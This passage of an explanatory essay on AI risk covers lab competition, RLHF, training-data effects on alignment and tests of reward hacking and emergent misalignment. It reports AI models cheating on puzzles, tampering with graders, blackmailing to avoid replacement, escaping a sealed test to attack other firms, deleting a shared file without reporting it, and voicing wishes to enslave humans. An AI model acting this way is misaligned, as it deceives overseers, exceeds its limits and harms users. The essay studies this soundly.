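The need for money then changed OpenAI. In 2015 it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Later, in a statement about Musk's lawsuit, it said its structure had to change to attract enough capital. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November 2026. Building frontier models was supposed to give careful people influence, but it costs so much that they also have to answer to investors.

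Altman has said that the warnings themselves sped up AI development. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, so "more than anyone" is probably somewhat exaggerated, but he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI.

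His "Manhattan Project for AI" also recalls an earlier case of this reasoning. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The physics was right and the fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission eight months earlier. But by 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb during the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Allied investigators learned late in 1944 how little the Germans had done. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the American project, and the rest carried on. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. He may have blamed himself too much,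 because Roosevelt's first committee provided only $6,000 for experiments, and the large project followed a British report of 1941.

Musk wrote in February 2016 that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be true for someone who only wants to win, but overestimating a rival is also harmful when the goal is to reduce the risk, because it is a reason to hurry. He thought the chance that DeepMind would create what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind didn't create one in that time, which is consistent with a 10% forecast, and OpenAI set off the public race in 2022 with ChatGPT.

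The claim that somebody will build powerful AI anyway also becomes truer as more people act on it. Each company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, but some of those companies exist because their founders reasoned the same way. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and an adviser to OpenAI at its launch, made a related complaint in his September 2026 speech at the UN Security Council. He said the companies admit that their products could be catastrophic, then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

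Amodei replies that the Race to the Top means showing that careful practices are possible and making competitors adopt them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to do this, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful fact would be when comparable systems would have appeared without these companies, but nobody can observe that. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a conversational model that it was keeping from the public. Something like ChatGPT would therefore probably have appeared without OpenAI. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out a competitor within four months, so OpenAI seems to have made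 the public race start sooner. OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, had also shown in 2020 that language models improve predictably with size, which gave every company a reason to buy more computers.

A short gap between the leader and its followers doesn't show that AI would have arrived at about the same time whoever led. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making AI safe would take many years and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. But followers learn from the leader what works, and they might have been much slower with nobody to follow.

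The companies' case also needs evidence that safety practices spread. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is his own account, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The public record is partly consistent with his account. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies at the time, so the later ones might have appeared anyway. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Within three weeks, the main companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that,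 according to Amodei, encouraged similar steps.

It is also unclear whether the practices work. OpenAI's founders meant it to be the careful builder, but in July 2026 it disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test and attacked at least two other companies over the internet (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Amodei writes that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

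The companies have taken different positions on legislation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. The next year Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which became law. By July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that the three agreed on independent testing and an American-led body, but not on the federal government's role.

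Their influence has not yet produced a federal law. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The legislators who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI did not think those laws were enough. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called coordinated slowing by the companies "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

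### Slow down or leave

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they wanted the tools in case slowing became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By the next day, the statement had 1,224 signatures, including Amodei's, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

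The signers wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This counts against the hope that careful people could control the pace by being at the frontier, since the signers were already there and were asking a government for help. But their position also got people to listen to them. Nate Soares of MIRI thought they had still understated the danger. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September, within nine hours of one another.

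In October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave. He grants that they have "real reasons to continue", including access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks their work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports Coxon's warning that the industry had not grasped what was at stake.

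Bengio was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. If LawZero succeeds, safety researchers will need frontier companies less. Bengio had also briefed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei without running a frontier company himself, although few people outside those companies have his reputation.

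Following his advice would affect the companies unequally. In a count that thezvi reprints, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the July statement, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. If the signers are the people most likely to leave, Anthropic would lose the largest share of its staff, which would be bad if worried staff make a company safer. Bengio can answer that it matters little which company leads, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such AI safely.

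On 30 November Amodei proposed that American law should require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each frontier company, and let the government block dangerous models. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic would begin with 14 days as an experiment. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argued on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. In 2015 Altman had thought it almost impossible to stop AI, but he was now proposing to hold it back by agreement.

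The waiting period would provide less time than Amodei had hoped for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that 60 days would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and 14 days by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is almost as good. At that rate, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use models from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in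 thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs of regulation and small companies can't. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

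Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies, but Sacks had already questioned how long that limit would last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he criticized a draft bill covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He said Anthropic had written the bill. Unlike Arrhenius, Sacks allowed for growth. A start-up that uses a hundredth of that amount and triples its use every year would pass the threshold in just over four years. Congress could address this by raising the threshold as frontier models use more computation.

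His point about fixed costs applies less well to the waiting period, which mainly hurts the company with the best new model. Still, Amodei had written in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he expected the leading companies to keep their position.

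## Safety research and warnings that may have raised the risk

Critics say some safety research and warnings may have added to the danger they were meant to reduce, partly by speeding up AI. Some safety researchers developed a way to make language models do what users ask, which also made the models easier to sell. Others wrote about how AI systems might turn against people, and AI companies later trained models on that writing along with much of the rest of the internet.

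### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A newly trained language model only continues text. If someone types a question, it may answer with five more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps to turn such a model into an assistant:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
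2. The model writes two or more answers to each of many new requests, and people mark which they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
4. The first model practises on further requests, and an algorithm adjusts it so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In the usual version, if the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. But the scores measure what raters like, so a model that flatters them can score well without being more useful, which is a form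 of reward hacking.

Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015, and from 2017 he worked on it at OpenAI under Dario Amodei. He explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by their likely consequences, then train it to take the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. But more ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same techniques. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

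### Christiano's defence and his critics

The method was good for business. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had not been trained this way. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, which it released that November. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

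Christiano published his defence that same month. He argued that RLHF had so far made little difference to anyone's income, that imitation alone worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to a free and convenient chat window, a better underlying model, and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

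OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, can be roughly compared with its successor, text-davinci-003, which learned from a reward model. Christiano had seen evidence of only a modest improvement between them. However, the older model had also benefited from human feedback, because it imitated answers that human reviewers rated highly, and the two models may have differed in their other training data.

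Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for threatening its users. He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models trained by imitation did not.

They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have done the work. Habryka said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind is a partial exception, because by September 2022 it had used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow. But Geoffrey Irving, who helped create Sparrow, had previously led this work on language models at OpenAI, so Sparrow is weak evidence that the idea would have spread without the safety researchers.

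Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had seemed to. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

If safety research halves the remaining risk every five years, as assumed earlier for illustration, losing four weeks of research raises the risk by about 1%, and losing 16 weeks raises it by about 4%. So even on Habryka's highest estimate, RLHF would have been worth developing if it cut the total risk by a little over 4%. This calculation attributes all of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, but it leaves out Habryka's other worry, that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race and made regulation harder.

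Nobody has measured whether RLHF cut the risk by that much. Christiano argues that researchers learn more from a working method and its failures than from guessing about them in advance. But he admitted that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models like GPT-3. He had misjudged the pace, expecting schemes such as debate to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. He thought the best argument against his work's value was that researchers could have waited. If RLHF did harm overall, though, the mistake was in the action taken, because Christiano was right that developers needed a way to make models do what people want.

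Another reader thought Christiano's own argument undermined him. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He is right, but by the same reasoning, if companies would have developed RLHF six months later without him, he can take credit only for what safety researchers learned in those six months.

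Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems. A model that has learned to please raters looks safe, so its developers may not search for a deeper fix. Christiano doubted that they would have searched for one without RLHF, since they could patch most of the same faults in cruder ways. He added that holding back useful methods would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make later progress more abrupt. One reader replied that it would be better still if people then decided not to rush.

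### Safety scores and general ability

Christiano warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed why the two are easy to confuse. They combined the results of 12 tests of general ability into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with high scores also ranked high on well-known safety benchmarks.

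They used a rank correlation, which is 100% if the two orders match exactly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. A negative figure in this table means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
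| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −37% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −67% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three benchmarks tracked ability at least as closely as those tests tracked each other. A company could train a larger model, do no safety work, and truthfully report a better "alignment" score. The choice of formula can also matter. When Ren and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, scores from one common formula had a 20% correlation with accuracy, and scores from another had a 95.5% correlation.

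These figures are dated, since the study used models such as Llama 3 70B, which are far weaker than today's. They show that scores for ethical knowledge and helpful answers tend to rise without any special effort, not that these qualities are worthless for safety.

Comparisons between models also don't show what RLHF does to any one of them. RLHF may contribute to the sycophancy result, since raters may reward agreement. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −66%, in models that had not yet been turned into chat assistants.

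### Warnings as training data

Arrhenius's writing about carbon dioxide did not affect how much heat the gas traps, but language models learn from what people write. If a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model draws on training text about how AI assistants behave, including stories and essays in which they deceive people and resist being switched off. Publishing an alignment argument may therefore help create the mechanism it describes.

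Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, named this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He has also called it "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Anthropic had published an early test that January, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of artificial documents about Anthropic's model, Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other as never doing it. Neither contained examples of the behaviour. In the largest model they tested, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after training on the first set, and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, so the difference came from their claims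 about Claude.

The worst behaviour was rare. In 0.09% of cases, one model trained on the first set tried to tamper with the code that graded its work, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary model. Further training that was more realistic removed this difference and left only slight increases in milder reward hacking.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, training models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in what they had read about AI. For one model, they used a list of key terms to remove most text about AI, about 9% of the documents. For others, they added artificial articles, stories and research papers in which an AI faced a tempting choice and behaved either badly or well. When added throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the text, or five billion tokens (word fragments), roughly as much as 40,000 books.

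The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Of the questions, 2,671 were drawn from articles and similar sources, and the added documents covered the situations in them. The rest came from a textbook, and none of the added documents covered them. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, which here consisted of imitation and a simpler method related to RLHF.

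| What the model read about AI | Covered questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Covered questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary text, plus bad AI throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary text, plus bad AI at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Ordinary text, plus good AI throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Ordinary text, plus good AI at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

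Text about AI clearly changed the models' answers, but it is less clear that warnings made them worse. The filter removed almost everything about AI, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 45% to 31% came from removing warnings and how much from removing films or product news. The 45% may also partly reflect confusion. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text leaned most towards one answer position. The increase to 51% is weak evidence for the same reason, but 74% is well above what guessing would produce.

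After post-training, whether text about bad AI had raised or lowered misaligned choices depended on when it was added to the training data. Adding it at the very end raised them from 35% to 46%, but adding it throughout lowered them to 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to find and correct in later training, though they have no firm explanation. Warnings that have been online for years are probably more like the text added throughout, since companies don't usually save them for the end of training.

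The good results may not last either. An earlier abstract of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their rates before post-training. That matters because businesses often retrain models for their own purposes.

The experiment had other limits. The models were small, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than passing up a chance to misbehave in the middle of a long task. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their post-training did not target the kinds of misbehaviour they measured.

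### What happened in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on as many about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but given no safety training. On questions like those in the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps.

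The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. On most tests of conversation, the copy that had read about good AI and the copy that had read about bad AI performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. The copy that had read about bad AI did better than the one that had read about good AI on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, but worse on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. In tests where the models acted on their own, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. Its researchers think any discussion of alignment may help by making the subject more prominent to the model. They also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

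Anthropic got a more lasting effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. This cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

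The two results are compatible. Anthropic described a whole character and its reasons, while OpenAI reused short scenarios that Tice and colleagues had written to match their own questions.

Anthropic also believes the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. A model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, as if it were falling back on what it had read about AI in general. But they did not retrain the model without the evil-AI text, so they haven't shown that the text caused the blackmail. Good stories could help whether the problem came from science fiction, accounts of human blackmailers, or too little safety training.

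### Whether to keep the warnings private

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the study by Hu and colleagues to argue that publishing descriptions of how AI might do harm could make AI more likely to do it. If so, publishing the alignment argument could be a mistake even if the argument is entirely correct, and the failure would again be in the fourth link.

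The AI Futures Project has more reason than most to worry, since Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on its scenario *AI 2027*. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" beside all the other text that shapes a model, and that getting people to think about the future of AI does more good. If the effect turns out to be serious, the group wants companies to clean their training data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing alignment. The amounts of text in the experiments support the first point, since a single essay is tiny beside 40,000 books, or even the 4,000 or so that it took to reach 74%.

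Martin Randall, commenting on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, found it hard to imagine a case in which writing warnings about AI misalignment was a mistake. He argued that if ordinary text almost never makes a model misaligned, the warnings did negligible harm and only wasted time. But writing them would be a mistake if they did make models misaligned, companies failed to clean their training data, and the warnings persuaded nobody to be more careful.

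The experiments suggest that companies can do better than that. When trained on almost no text about AI, the small model chose misaligned actions 31% of the time. When trained on all the ordinary text about AI, including the warnings, plus the documents about good AI, it did so 9% of the time before post-training and 13% after. Tice and colleagues drew on published AI safety writing to decide which situations those documents should cover, so without the warnings they would have known much less about what to teach. The treatment lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

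The case for keeping technical details private is stronger. Tice and colleagues note that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when they are watching. Stories about good AI wouldn't remove that knowledge. Developers could leave such material out of the training data, and its writers could block the programs that collect text from their websites. Other researchers could still read it.

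## Objections to alignment arguments and what tests of AI models show

Ångström's saturation argument and the belief that the oceans would absorb the carbon dioxide were reasonable when scientists first made them, but later work showed that both were wrong. Alignment arguments have met objections that once seemed just as reasonable:

- A capable system will understand what people mean, and will therefore do it.
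- Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task, happens only in toy settings.
- A bad habit that a system learns on one task stays with that task.
- Language models have no goals, so nobody needs to worry about their goals.

Researchers have now run tests relevant to all four objections. We can't predict the results from the greenhouse history, because objections are often right. For example, scientists correctly rejected Ewing and Donn's theory that an ice-free Arctic would bring on an ice age.

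### Understanding an instruction and following it

Early writing on alignment often describes machines that take people too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes she were farther from it, and the wish-granting machine throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

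Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, usually did what he intended, even when his literal words meant something else, and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguished two ways an instruction can fail. It may not capture what the person wants, or the machine may not be disposed to follow it. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that the first was turning out to be easier. In his view, developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and trust its answer about as much as an ordinary person's.

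Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand people, and that the hard part was getting it to care. MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports them, since it says building systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" is not sufficient. But Barnett had already granted this and asked readers not to take him as saying otherwise.

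Barnett's objection about the order of events was stronger, and he was right that the early alignment argument did badly on this point. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, machines would understand English only just before they became overwhelmingly powerful, too late for anyone to use the ability to make them safer. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language skills so early.

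Some people claim that understanding is enough, though Barnett did not. According to his summary of the debate, they describe language models as more or less safe genies that do what you intend. The best argument for this is that a language model gets both its understanding and its behaviour from human writing and ratings, so the two should agree. Researchers can test this by giving a model a plain rule, making it useful to break the rule, and checking whether the model follows it.

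*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 computer-security puzzles. A model passes a puzzle by producing a hidden string of characters, and it can cheat by looking up a published solution. The first version of the test gave no instruction about cheating, the second told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, and the third listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest version, eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more than they had with no instruction.

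Judging by what they write while working, some models cheat knowingly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In other cases the models may have misunderstood the rules. When AISI asked models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

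An experiment on teams of AI agents suggests how such a misunderstanding can arise. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, and only 7% of agents working alone cheated this way. Other agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

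Some of these agents wrote that, judging by the record, the method seemed acceptable. A new employee who sees colleagues ignoring a rule may draw the same conclusion. This partly supports the objection, because the agents were working out what the people in charge would tolerate, but they still didn't do what the rule's author asked.

Understanding does help, since plain instructions removed about three-quarters of the cheating in Kouremetis's test. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in Vaid's experiments, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But the objection wrongly assumes that a model will follow a rule because it understands it. Whether it does depends on how its developers trained it.

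### Cheating outside toy settings

In 2016 OpenAI published a video of an AI agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent had learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, because circling scored more. Understandably, people saw this kind of behavior, known as reward hacking, as an amusing fault in crude games. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says it was long "a theoretical curiosity" in classical reinforcement learning, the kind of training by trial and reward that produced the boat agent.

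Other evidence suggested that the problem was small in modern systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a set of security puzzles. But in Kouremetis's test, models given no instruction about cheating passed 41.5% of the time, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so about 15% of these runs ended in a dishonest pass. That is about fifty times the earlier figure, although newer models and a closer search for cheating may explain part of the difference.

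AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time without being asked to. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

Security puzzles may encourage cheating because they ask a model to break into things. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, uses more ordinary work. Its reward-hacking test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The last figure in this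 table comes from the same source.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The agent that deleted the file behaved much like the broom that flooded the room. Barnett had written that he did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. His forecast holds up fairly well for the models at the top of the table but badly for the one at the bottom.

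The low scores can also be misleading, because Gray Swan averages over its scenarios. A score of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would then encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests.

Deleting a file is a small harm, but the usual reason for caring about it is that the same model may cheat when more is at stake, as the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. That reasoning assumes that behavior on low-stakes tasks carries over to high-stakes ones, which needs its own evidence.

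Outside tests, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 online complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 622 as destructive actions, and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about an agent that wrecks their work than about one that does it properly. The collection shows that users of real products complain of this behaviour, but not how common it is.

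Reward hacking also occurs outside toy settings. A more defensible objection is that careful training can make it rare, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is good evidence for that.

### From one task to another

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. They write that they had expected the model to learn only this narrow behavior. That was a natural expectation, since a programmer who writes sloppy code is not especially likely to praise dictators.

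The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes responded to harmless questions unrelated to programming by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before the training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

In one comparison by Betley and colleagues, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on security, and training on the same code did not have this effect. They suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the code. A model trained to slip flaws into people's programs may learn to act like someone who wishes them harm.

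These models learned from bad examples that researchers had written into the training data. The same behavior would be more worrying in a model that discovered cheating during ordinary training. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning went on to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious people.

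Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in a simpler setting. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and told it about possible cheats, such as ending the program before the test could run. They then tested it in simulated conversations meant to draw out deception and other misconduct, and in two longer scenarios. In one of these, the model was an assistant at a trading firm that would expand its AI trading if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could fabricate evidence of a violation.

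Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so some other effect of the training is unlikely to have caused it.

In another version, Jose and Stastny added a line to the instructions saying that cheating counted as good behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. Anthropic had found the same effect, though researchers at AISI saw no measurable benefit when they tried the method on other models. If the finding is right, the misalignment comes less from the cheating itself than from what cheating implies about the kind of system the model is.

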